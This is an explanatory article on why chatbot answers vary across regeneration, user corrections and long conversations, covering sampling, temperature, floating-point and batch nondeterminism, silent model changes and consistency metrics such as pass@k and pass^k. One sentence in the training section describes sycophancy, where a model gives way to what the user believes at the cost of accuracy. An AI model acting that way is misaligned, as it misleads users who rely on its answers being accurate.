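# Why chatbots change their answers: regeneration, user corrections and conversation history

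## How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude sends the user's words to a large language model and displays the text that comes back. A user who asks the same question twice may get two different replies. An answer may also change after the user writes "Are you sure?" or proposes a different one, and a question asked late in a long conversation may get a different reply than it would have at the start. These changes look much alike on the screen but have different causes, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the model generates text.

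### From text to probabilities

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or even single bytes. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, a token in the company's Claude models represents about 3.5 characters of English. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Given the text so far, the model scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate to come next.

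*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the calculation. The model converts each token of the text into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic. Attention, an operation inside those layers, mixes information from earlier positions into later ones, so the list at the last position reflects the whole text. The model then compares this final list with a stored list for each token in the vocabulary, and a close match gives a high score. The scores can be negative and need not add up to 1, so the softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

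Their toy example is a customer-support system whose text so far reads "refund order please", with four candidates for the next token. Looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking for clarification 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. Softmax converts these scores into probabilities of about 0.64, 0.20, 0.14 and 0.02. Nothing has been chosen at random yet, so the same text, model and arithmetic give the same four probabilities every time.

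The scores depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts the weights so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. The resulting model predicts text but is not yet very good at answering questions. It may continue a question with another question, as happens in an exam paper. Developers then train it further on chosen examples and on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Anthropic describes it, people rank two or more texts and the training shifts the weights towards outputs that resemble the higher-ranked ones. After that, the likely continuation of a question is a helpful reply. The model still produces one token at a time, but its probabilities now reflect what the raters liked as well as the patterns of human writing. If raters like agreement,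 the training can favour sycophancy, which means giving way to what the user seems to believe or want at the cost of accuracy.

### The draw

A separate piece of software, the decoder, picks the token. The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. The alternative is sampling, in which the decoder lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, generates a pseudo-random number in that range, and takes the token whose stretch of the line contains the number. In the support example, a number below 0.64 selects the order lookup, and a number just above 0.64 selects the escalation.

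The decoder adds the token to the text, the model computes the probabilities for the next one, and the loop repeats until the model produces a stop token or the reply reaches a length limit. Each token therefore affects all the later ones. If the decoder happens to draw "Yes" at the start of a reply, the model will usually go on to give reasons for yes, even if "No" was almost as likely.

Hydari and Iqbal also calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 different sequences of 20 tokens, so the same answer can be worded in an enormous number of ways. Reasoning models, which write intermediate working before their final answer, produce that working with the same loop. A different draw early in the working can lead to a different conclusion, even if the user never sees the working.

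Temperature controls how much the draw can wander from the likeliest tokens. It is a number, T, by which the software divides every score before applying softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here z_i is the score of token i. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between scores, so the most likely token is drawn more often, and a temperature above 1 does the opposite. In the support example, the probability of the order lookup is 0.64 at T = 1, 0.87 at T = 0.5 and 0.45 at T = 2. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software generally treats temperature 0 as greedy decoding. Anthropic warns that identical inputs can produce different outputs even then. These differences come from the numerical work on the servers, not from the draw. Many decoders also discard unlikely tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling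 keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

Most deployed systems have a default temperature between 0.6 and 1.0, according to La Rosa (2026) in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*. A typical chatbot therefore chooses its words partly at random, and on some of the newest models the user cannot turn this off. OpenAI tells developers in *Using GPT-6* to remove the temperature setting from their requests unless they have switched reasoning off, and GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in that family, does not allow reasoning to be switched off. Claude Opus 5 returns an error if a request sets any temperature other than the default, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*. Anyone who tests these models therefore has to ask each question many times.

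### What the model receives at each turn

Training sets the model's weights, and they do not change while a user talks to the chatbot. The model can take earlier messages into account because the chat software normally sends it the whole transcript again at every turn, with the new message at the end. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, describes the service as stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing between requests and the developer always sends the full history. OpenAI describes its text-generation requests in the same way.

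Both companies also offer to store the transcript on their servers, so the developer's program only has to send what is new. The model still works from the same text. When developers use OpenAI's chained responses, for example, the company still bills them for all the earlier tokens as input.

Anthropic's guide adds that a developer can write the earlier "assistant" turns in a transcript, so they need not have come from Claude. The model has no separate record of what it produced before, only a text with labels showing whose turn is whose. An experimenter can therefore insert a wrong answer that the model never gave and see how it affects the next reply.

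A chatbot's model writes each reply from a body of text called its context, which contains the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. Anything the chatbot picks up about a user during a chat is added to this text and does not change the model itself. Features that seem to let a chatbot remember past conversations can also work by adding stored notes to the context.

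The context also has a maximum size, called the context window, which must also fit the reply. For Claude Opus 5 it is a million tokens. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) says that models are usually given the full conversation history, but that products such as the coding assistants Claude Code and Codex summarise or discard parts of it. A remark the user can still see may therefore be missing from the context, or be there only in summary.

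### Three operations on one distribution

The answer distribution gives the probability of each answer for a given model, decoder settings and context. It is written p(y | x, c), the probability of answer y given question x and context c. Strictly, the question is part of the context too, but it has its own symbol because it stays the same in what follows, while the text around it may change.

If an answer is a sequence of n tokens, its probability is the product of the probabilities of the tokens, each one given those before it:

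$$p(y \mid x, c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, c, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

The probability that a chatbot gives a particular answer is the sum of the probabilities of every wording that expresses it. For a reasoning model, the sum must also include every chain of reasoning that could lead to that answer. Nobody can calculate this sum for a real chatbot, so researchers estimate the distribution of answers by sampling many responses to the same prompt.

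Pressing the regenerate button draws a new answer y from the same context c. Any difference between the two answers comes from random sampling, apart from numerical noise on the servers.

A challenge is a message in which the user doubts or denies the answer without giving an alternative or a reason. A correction is a message in which the user gives or argues for a different answer, which may be right or wrong. In both cases, the context now also includes the model's first answer, y₁, and the user's message, u, so the next answer comes from p(y | x, c, y₁, u).

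A longer conversation adds many user turns and replies to c, some perhaps on other subjects, before the question comes up again.

A changed answer is hard to interpret because the chatbot samples a new answer each time a user challenges it, corrects it or continues the conversation. The added text may have changed the probabilities of the possible answers, or the probabilities may be the same and the new sample differed by chance.

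The second effect can be large. Suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and C, each one token long, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Two independent draws agree if both give A, both give B or both give C, so the probability of agreement is 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54. A user who regenerates once will therefore see the answer change 46% of the time.

The chance of getting a different answer also depends on which answer came first. A new answer will differ from the first 30% of the time if the first was A, and 90% of the time if it was C. A user who got C, objected, and then got A may well think the objection caused the change, although asking again without objecting would have replaced C 90% of the time.

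Lowering the temperature to 0.5 doubles the scores, because each score is divided by the temperature. Since the probabilities are proportional to *e* raised to the scores, this is the same as squaring each probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The squares are 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.54, so the new probabilities are about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02.

| Temperature | A | B | C | Probability that two draws agree |
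|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy decoding) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.39 |

Agreement has risen from 0.54 to about 0.83, although the model's weights, the question and the context are unchanged. Whether the answers have improved depends on which one is correct. The share of correct answers rises from 70% to 91% if A is correct, but falls from 20% to 7% if B is. If B is correct, greedy decoding would give the wrong answer every time.

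In longer answers, temperature acts on each token separately, so the squaring does not apply exactly to whole answers. The general pattern still appears in experiments. *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) reports that as the temperature rose from 0 to 1.5, the consistency rate of the model Mistral Large fell from 0.973 to 0.828 in one study and from 0.911 to 0.611 in another. *LLM4Trust* (2026) ran each model five times on the same task at each temperature. Lower temperatures gave more consistent outputs, but accuracy showed no clear relation to temperature across the models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.

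A larger comparison found that temperature had almost no effect on recall. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested four open-weight models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma-4-31B, on 1,094 questions at temperatures 0 and 1. The share of questions with complete recall differed by less than half a percentage point between the two temperatures for every model.

High temperatures can sharply lower a model's test scores, however. La Rosa tested thirteen open-weight models on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and six lost between 17 and 38 percentage points when the temperature went from 0.7 to 1.3. The losses came from replies that ran to the length limit or never stated an answer, which looks more like a breakdown in the writing than a loss of knowledge.

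Temperature can make a chatbot seem more or less consistent without changing the weights it learned in training. A challenge, a correction or fifty earlier turns can change the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, even before temperature is applied. That change may follow a good argument or mere insistence, which leaves open what a changed answer shows about what the model knows.

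## Why the same question gets different answers

A question can stay the same on the screen while other things that shape the reply change. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, write the output of a language model as a function of everything that can affect it. Slightly simplified, and in the notation used above, it reads

$$y = F(x, c, s, M, D, B)$$

Here x is the question, c is the text around it, and s is the seed, the number that starts the pseudo-random generator. M is the model with its weights, and D is the deployment, which includes the serving software and the processors it runs on. B is the batch of other users' requests that the server handles at the same time. A user who repeats the question keeps x fixed but has little control over the rest. Sampling varies s, rounding in the arithmetic lets B affect the answer, and the company that runs the service can change c, M and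 D without telling anyone.

### Sampling and seeds

Sampling usually accounts for most of the variation. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports repeated runs of the same prompts on two small, older models. At temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs and Llama 3.1 8B in about 9%. At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced a new text. These figures count any change in wording as a different output, even if the meaning is the same. The next section covers measures that compare meaning.

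Software can replay the randomness in sampling because it comes from a pseudo-random generator. Starting from the same seed produces the same sequence of numbers, which leads to the same tokens as long as the probabilities are the same. Xin and colleagues sampled 512 replies to school maths problems at temperature 1 with fixed seeds, and every reply was identical when they ran it again alongside different requests. This worked only because they had also removed the rounding differences described below. If nothing else changes, a regenerate button therefore needs a new seed to produce different text.

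### Rounding and other people's requests

GPT-4o-mini's answers varied even at temperature 0, where greedy decoding involves no random sampling. That variation starts in the arithmetic that produces the scores. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1230, 4 and 4. Working from the left, 1230 + 4 is 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding the second 4 gives 1230 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 8, and 1230 + 8 is 1238, which rounds to 1240.

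*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives a more extreme case. Eight numbers whose exact sum is zero produced 102 different totals when added in 10,000 random orders. The totals were all tiny, but a large language model does billions of additions for every token, and many models run in bfloat16, a number format precise to only two or three decimal digits.

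The order of addition changes because servers process requests in batches of varying size. When a batch is large, each core of the processor can take one whole sum. When a batch is small, some cores would have nothing to do, so the software splits each sum into parts, gives the parts to different cores and adds up the partial results. A sum over 1,000 earlier tokens might run straight through in a large batch and in four groups of 250 in a small one, and the two totals can differ in their last digits. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, so their number affects the rounding in the calculations behind the user's reply, although their requests pass no information into it.

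Xin and colleagues describe how reusing stored results can also change the rounding. Servers often keep the intermediate results for text they have already processed. When a server reuses some of these results, it groups the additions differently than when it starts from nothing. A user who retries a question straight away may get a differently rounded calculation for this reason alone.

These differences matter only when two tokens are almost tied for first place. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows such a case from two greedy runs of one model on the same question. In the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so greedy decoding wrote "know". In the second, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it wrote "have". The gap in the first run corresponds to a difference of about 0.125 between the two tokens' scores. For scores between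 16 and 32, that is one rounding step in bfloat16, so the smallest possible change in one score could have closed the gap. From that token on, the two replies can diverge.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to the scheduling of parallel threads on the processor, a common explanation at the time. Thinking Machines Lab quotes their paper and disagrees. Its researchers ran the same matrix multiplication on the same data 1,000 times and got bit-for-bit identical results. They also point out that a language model producing text normally uses no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first. By their account, a server that received exactly the same set of requests would return the same replies. The replies look random to a user because the user cannot see the other requests.

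Their main experiment fits this account. They sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Alibaba's large open-weight model Qwen3-235B and let each reply run to 1,000 tokens. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. At the 103rd token, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and 8 with "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so both were correct.

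The team then replaced the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the processor, with batch-invariant ones. These add up the numbers for each request in the same order however many other requests share the batch. With the new kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical. The prompt, weights and decoding rule had not changed, so the dependence on the batch had caused the variation.

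### How far a rounding difference can spread

The Feynman test counts different texts, whether or not their conclusions differ. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) measured whether answers to maths and programming problems also changed. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with 7 or 8 billion weights under twelve combinations of GPU type (two types), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32 requests). They repeated the tests in bfloat16, in FP16 (also a 16-bit format, but with three more binary digits of precision) and in the 32-bit format FP32. The main tests used greedy decoding.

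The largest effect was in a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024. In bfloat16, its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve configurations, which means the best and worst results were at least 17 points apart. The abstract understates this spread as "up to 9% variation". The standard deviation of the model's reply length on a given problem averaged more than 9,000 tokens. For the two models that answer without long reasoning, the standard deviations were below 2 points for accuracy and about 210 tokens or less for reply length. In FP32, the variation on this test disappeared for all four models.

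Rounding affects reasoning models more, partly because they write longer replies. Suppose each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being so close to a tie that rounding changes it. A 200-token reply then has a 2% chance of splitting somewhere, and a 10,000-token reply has a 63% chance. Yuan and colleagues also found that the two most likely tokens often have very similar probabilities in reasoning models. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, more than 90% of problems split at some point in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. An early split leaves thousands of tokens in which one version of the reasoning can go wrong and the other can recover.

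Xin and colleagues found much less effect on final answers when they tested larger models. They gave 1,319 school maths problems to Qwen3-30B-A3B and Llama-3.1-70B with greedy decoding, sending 8 at a time, then 64, then all at once.

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems on which the text changed with the load | 790 (60%) | 484 (37%) |
| Problems on which the final answer changed | 33 (2.5%) | 16 (1.2%) |
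| Accuracy at the three loads | 93.7–94.0% | 94.6–94.9% |

Both models solved about 94% of these problems, so for most of the problems, nearly every line of reasoning probably led to the same answer. AIME problems are much harder for a model with 7 billion weights. Rounding seems to change an answer mainly when the model was already close to reaching a different one.

### Why services still vary

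Software that removes the effect of batches has existed since at least September 2025, but it slows the server down. In the Thinking Machines Lab tests, a standard system produced 1,000 short replies from a small model in 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a worse problem for a busy service. When one request in a batch needed determinism, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and its throughput fell by 56%. The paper suggests that this may be why deterministic systems are mostly used for debugging and verification. Yuan and colleagues report that using FP32 instead of bfloat16 doubles both memory use and running time.

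Later work has reduced the slowdown. Xin and colleagues kept many of the fast kernels and fixed only the few values through which the batch affects which kernel is used. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, while the deterministic modes built into two widely used serving programs took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. The speed depends on tuning the system to the expected traffic, and in one test, settings tuned for short chats took more than four times as long on long documents. The guarantee also holds only within one deployment. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that the batch-invariant kernels from Thinking Machines Lab still give results that depend on the type of GPU, so moving a request to a different type can change the reply.

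### Changes behind the screen

A company can also change the model itself. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with language models, lists silent model updates among the reasons commercial services return different outputs for identical inputs. To limit this, its researchers ran the methods they compared on the same day and fixed the model version wherever the provider allowed it. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) describes a stricter precaution, in which the researchers sent all their requests to several commercial models within three minutes on 1 September 2026 and recorded the model name returned with each reply. For each model, the name was the same in all 200 replies.

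However, a model's name does not prove which model is running. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, asked models to count long rows of identical items and found that each model fails at characteristic lengths and gives characteristic wrong answers. They used this pattern as a fingerprint to check a reseller that offered models under ten Claude names, four GPT names and two Grok names. The eight Claude names they tested all gave the same fingerprint, although the genuine models have very different ones. The GPT and Grok names they tested matched a single small OpenAI model. The reseller's operator confirmed both findings. The reseller was not one of the large AI companies, but its customers would have got the same model whichever of those eight Claude names they chose.

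The context can also change without the user seeing it, through new hidden instructions or stored memories, which may include a correction the user made in an earlier chat. A service that searches the web adds its search results. Sonar, one of the models in the lottery test, searches by default, so it may work from different text when asked the same question again. Extra text does not always change the answer. On the reseller's Claude route, Dai and Fan put up to 20,000 tokens of neutral instructions before their counting task, and every reply they checked stayed the same. But most instructions have little to do with counting letters, and a stored note about a user's job or health could easily affect the answer to a question about either.

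A regenerate or retry button draws a new answer from an unchanged context only if the product sends the same transcript, hidden instructions and memories to the same model. If the user chooses another model through the button, the second answer comes from a different distribution of answers. If the button adds a request for a shorter or more detailed reply, the context has changed. A service that routes each request to a faster or slower model may also send the second attempt to a different model without telling the user. Users can't judge how much one model varies from two such answers unless they know that none of this happened. A developer who sends the full transcript to a fixed model version can rule out most of these changes, but not the rounding differences.

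### The loss of the temperature setting

Until recently, a developer who wanted steadier answers could at least set the temperature to 0, but companies have withdrawn that option from many newer models. Of the 205 models that Dai and Fan tested, 33 offered no control over temperature (27 from OpenAI, 5 from Anthropic and 1 from Google). The Anthropic models without it begin with Claude Opus 4.7. Another 25 of the 205 did not accept a seed. The current developer guides for GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, described in the previous section, continue this trend.

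Services respond differently when a program requests a temperature they do not support. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) requested temperature 0 on every call to four models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the setting, but Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 returned an error every time, so the study had to use their default settings.

DeepSeek's documentation for its reasoning model says that setting a temperature causes no error and has no effect. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) quotes this and checked it in June 2026 by sending DeepSeek's R1 the same problem twice at a requested temperature of 0. Both replies reached the same correct answer, but by different derivations, and the amount of reasoning differed by about 13%. Because there was no error message, a researcher who had not read the documentation might have reported the replies as greedy decoding when they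 were ordinary samples.

Google kept the temperature setting in Gemini 3 but strongly recommended leaving it at 1.0, because lower values could cause looping or weaker performance on complex maths and reasoning. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) quote this advice in *HALLUHARD* and followed it in their tests.

Providers often keep their default decoding settings secret too. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* lists them as unknown. An outside tester can still estimate how often a model gives each answer, but cannot tell how far the decoder has sharpened or flattened the model's own probabilities.

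The loss of temperature control may matter less than it seems, because temperature 0 did not guarantee consistent answers on a commercial service. Dai and Fan repeated their counting test five times on ten models, starting a little below the length at which each model usually begins to fail. Only one of the ten, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a temperature control, and it ran at temperature 0. If its replies had been deterministic, all five attempts at a given length would have been right or all five wrong. This happened at 83% of the lengths, compared with the 87% expected from independent random draws with the same accuracy, so temperature 0 made the model no more repeatable on these questions. Dai and Fan chose the range where the models were least certain, so the result does not show that temperature 0 is useless for easy questions.

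In the nine models without temperature control, individual replies varied in the same way, but the length at which each model stopped counting reliably barely changed, with a standard deviation between 0.7% and 6% over the five scans. A model's success rate on a task can be stable even when its individual replies vary.

### Reproducible and well-founded answers

If a company made its chatbot fully deterministic, the same question in the same context would always get the same answer. That answer would be reproducible, but it would be well-founded only if what the model has learned clearly favoured it over the alternatives. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 50.1% and "no" 49.9%, greedy decoding produces "yes" every time. A user who asks ten times sees ten identical answers, even though "no" was almost as probable each time.

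The choice between two near-equal answers can depend on an engineer's settings. Xin and colleagues ran their deterministic system on the school maths problems with two sets of tuning values, one for light traffic and one for heavy. Under either set, a repeated question gets the same reply. But Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 93.48% of the 1,319 problems with one set and 94.16% with the other, a difference of nine problems. So on at least nine problems the model, with the same weights, was right under one set and wrong under the other.

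Greedy decoding (temperature 0) can also distort a measurement of what a model knows. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, repeats Miller's argument against testing models this way. In his true/false example, moving from temperature 1 to 0 raised a variance from 1/12 to 1/4 and shifted an expected score from 2/3 to 3/4. Two simple cases reproduce these figures. In the first, the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Greedy decoding makes the model always right on questions where that probability is above one half and always wrong where it is below. The average score stays at one half, but the variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4. More draws per question cannot reduce this variance, because every draw gives the same result.

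For the second case, suppose that high probabilities are more common than low ones, with a density of 2p at probability p. The average score at temperature 1 is then

$$\int_0^1 p \cdot 2p \, dp = \frac{2}{3}$$

while the share of questions with a probability above one half is

$$\int_{1/2}^1 2p \, dp = \frac{3}{4}$$

Greedy decoding gives the second number. This number overstates the model's knowledge, because an answer counts in full even when it is only slightly more probable than the alternatives.

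Fan and colleagues tested directly whether lowering a chatbot's temperature, which makes its word choice less random, makes it more truthful. Their benchmark asks questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, each with two follow-ups, and requires the model to cite sources. A claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source does not exist or does not support it. In programming, a whole reply counts as one if it uses invented packages or functions. Temperature made almost no difference to the average hallucination rate of either model tested. Claude Opus 4.5, without web search, had a rate of 60.0% at temperature 0 and 59.6% at temperature 1, with no subject changing by more than 2 points. The Chinese model GLM-4.7 had rates of 77.1%, 77.2% and 77.5% at temperatures of 0, 0.6 and 1. These averages do not show whether the same claims were false at each temperature,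 so individual falsehoods may have changed even though the overall rate barely did.

Determinism lets a developer reproduce a fault and an outside auditor check that a given model produced a given reply. It would also help a researcher test whether a user's objection changed an answer. The resampling baseline, the rate at which answers change through a new draw alone, would be zero, so any change would have to come from the added text.

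The change could still have little to do with what the user wrote. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models*, slight changes to the prompts at temperature 0 raised GPT-4o-mini's share of distinct outputs from 24% to 57%. If a comma can change an answer from "yes" to "no", a different answer after "Are you sure?" does not show that the user's doubt caused the change. To test that, a researcher would have to compare the objection with neutral messages of similar length and know how probable the first answer was. A single deterministic reply does not reveal that probability, because an answer with a probability of 51% looks the same as one with a probability of 99%.

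## How consistency across repeated queries is measured

When researchers ask a model the same question many times, the consistency they find depends on what they count as the same answer, how many replies they collect, and whether they look at each question or only at a total score.

### Comparing the replies to one question

Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot ten times when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. Eight replies correctly give 1932, and two give 1933. Every reply is worded slightly differently.

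Exact match counts two replies as the same only if their texts are identical, so by this measure the chatbot gave ten different answers. It works well for multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single letter, and for checking whether a server is deterministic. It works less well for ordinary prose, because it counts replies as different even when they give the same answer in different words.

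Pairwise agreement is the share of all pairs of replies that give the same answer. Here the researcher first extracts the year from each reply. Ten replies form 45 pairs, of which 28 agree on 1932 and one agrees on 1933, so pairwise agreement is 29/45, or 64%. Over many samples, it averages to the probability that two new draws agree. Pairwise agreement does not show whether one answer is more likely than the others. Two equally likely answers give 50%, while one answer with a probability of 0.7 gives about 49% if the remaining 0.3 is spread over many rare answers.

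The share of replies that give the most common answer distinguishes those two cases, since it is 50% in one and 70% in the other. In the bridge example it is 80%. However, this measure does not reflect how the other replies are distributed, and small samples inflate it. If two answers are equally likely, one of them must appear at least twice in three draws, and the share of the most common answer averages 75% rather than the true 50%. With ten draws it still averages 62%.

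Some researchers set a pass mark for this share. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2025) counts a multiple-choice question as consistently answered if at least nine of ten replies choose the same option. The paper equates this with a model that gives one answer 99% of the time, and such a model would almost always pass. But some questions will pass by luck, because a model that gives one answer only 90% of the time still passes in 74% of attempts, and one that does so 80% of the time passes in 38%.

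All these measures ignore which answer is correct. A chatbot that gave 1933 eight times and 1932 twice would get exactly the same scores.

### Agreement in meaning

A long answer seldom contains one item, such as a year, that a researcher can extract and compare. One solution is to use an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts about similar things get similar lists. For two lists u and v, the usual measure is cosine similarity:

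$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

It equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and is lower when they diverge.

For *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, Siebers and Frantz (2026) gave DeepSeek-V3 the same research paper and the same 44 questions about the paper's use of data eight times in March 2026, each time in a new chat. The answers' average similarity across the 28 pairs of runs was 0.664. The one purely factual question, which asked for the publication reference, scored 0.921. Questions about what data the researchers had used averaged 0.750, and questions that asked for a reason averaged 0.551.

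Siebers and Frantz warn that cosine similarity captures only overlap in topic, so these numbers do not show that the explanations contradicted each other. Two replies that differ only by the word "not" can score as nearly identical, while two that make the same point in different words can score much lower.

A second language model can judge whether two answers mean the same thing. It may detect the "not", but its verdicts can also vary. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports ten runs of four such judges at temperature 0, on three sets of test prompts. The flip rate per item was 0.13% for a Claude Haiku model and between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a judge with a flip rate of 5% grades two sets of replies, some of the apparent inconsistency will come from the judge. A researcher can estimate how much by having the judge grade the same replies again.

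### At least one success, or success every time

For some tasks a program can check the result, for example by running tests on a piece of code. Researchers can then count successes without comparing the answers themselves. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

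$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

If a model solves a task 80% of the time, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds (pass@5) is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%, and the chance that all five succeed (pass^5) is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten attempts, pass@10 is even closer to 100% and pass^10 falls to 11%. Neither figure means much unless the reader knows k, the number of attempts.

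Pass@k is useful to a programmer who can run the tests and keep whichever attempt works. It is of little use for judging a customer-service chatbot, because a customer who gets a wrong answer can't pick out the right one from four other attempts. Pass^k is closer to what the company running that chatbot needs to know. τ-bench, a 2024 test of AI agents that deal with users and operate software tools, uses pass^k. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi, 2026) cites τ-bench as an example of measuring reliability through repeated trials.

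Models with the same average success rate on a benchmark can differ in both pass@k and pass^k. If a model solves every task 80% of the time, its chance of solving a task at least once in five attempts (pass@5) is almost 100%, and its chance of solving it all five times (pass^5) is 33%. If it always solves four-fifths of the tasks and never solves the rest, both are 80%. A wide gap between pass@k and pass^k therefore shows that the model's success varies from one attempt to the next on the same task.

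Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers estimate pass^k from recorded attempts. With c successes in n attempts, they can calculate the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no failure:

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If eight of ten attempts succeed, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^5, the probability that five attempts all succeed, is 22%. Raising the observed 80% success rate to the fifth power gives 33%. This shortcut overestimates pass^5 on average, because a lucky sample raises the fifth power by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it.

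Pass@k and pass^k measure success rather than consistency. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores zero on both, even though its answers are perfectly consistent.

### How many repeats are enough

A model can give the same answer three times even when it is uncertain, so a user who asks three times may wrongly conclude that it is certain. If one of two answers has a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, three draws all agree with a probability of 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 73%.

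A unanimous result does limit how common the other answers can be. If their combined probability is q, the probability that none of them appears in n draws is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a conventional upper limit for q, shown in the last column.

| Draws | Chance that all agree if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 | Upper limit for all other answers together after a unanimous result |
|---|---|---|
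| 3 | 73% | 63% |
| 5 | 59% | 45% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% |
| 30 | 4% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 3% |

A model can give the same answer three times in a row even if it usually gives a different one. To rule out, with 95% confidence, an alternative that appears once in a hundred replies takes about 300 repeats, and few studies can run that many for every question.

Finding the most common answer can take far fewer queries, unless two answers are almost equally common. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) studied this with language models acting as judges, using the majority of 50 verdicts on each item as the reference. A single verdict matched the reference 86.6% of the time. For the 15 questions whose verdicts varied most, a majority vote needed 15 trials to reach 90% agreement with the reference, and on the hardest of them even 50 trials were not enough for 95%. The paper recommends at least 10 to 20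 trials where high confidence matters.

### Error bars on a total score

Most published results are averages over a whole set of questions. Such a score can be off by chance because of the questions that happened to be in the test and because of the answers the model happened to draw. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates these two sources of error by treating the questions as a random sample from a much larger population. For question i, let x_i be the average score the model would get over endless draws, and let σ_i² be the variance of single draws around that average. If a researcher asks n questions K times each, the variance of the average score is

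$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right)$$

Var(x) is the variation between questions, which exists because some are harder than others. The other term is the average variation between draws on the same question. Asking each question more often reduces only the variation between draws, while adding new questions reduces both.

Miller applies this to the case described earlier, in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Var(x) is then 1/12, and the average variance between draws is 1/6. With 100 questions asked once each, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the score) is 5 percentage points. Asking each question four times reduces it to 3.5 points, and no number of repeats can bring it below 2.9. If the researcher instead uses the same 400 requests to ask 400 different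 questions, the standard error is 2.5 points.

Some tests don't require repeated queries. If the model answers with a single token and researchers can see the token probabilities, Miller recommends using the probability of the correct token as the score, which removes the variation from random sampling. This does not work for a reasoning model, because its final answer depends on the reasoning it generates first, which varies between runs.

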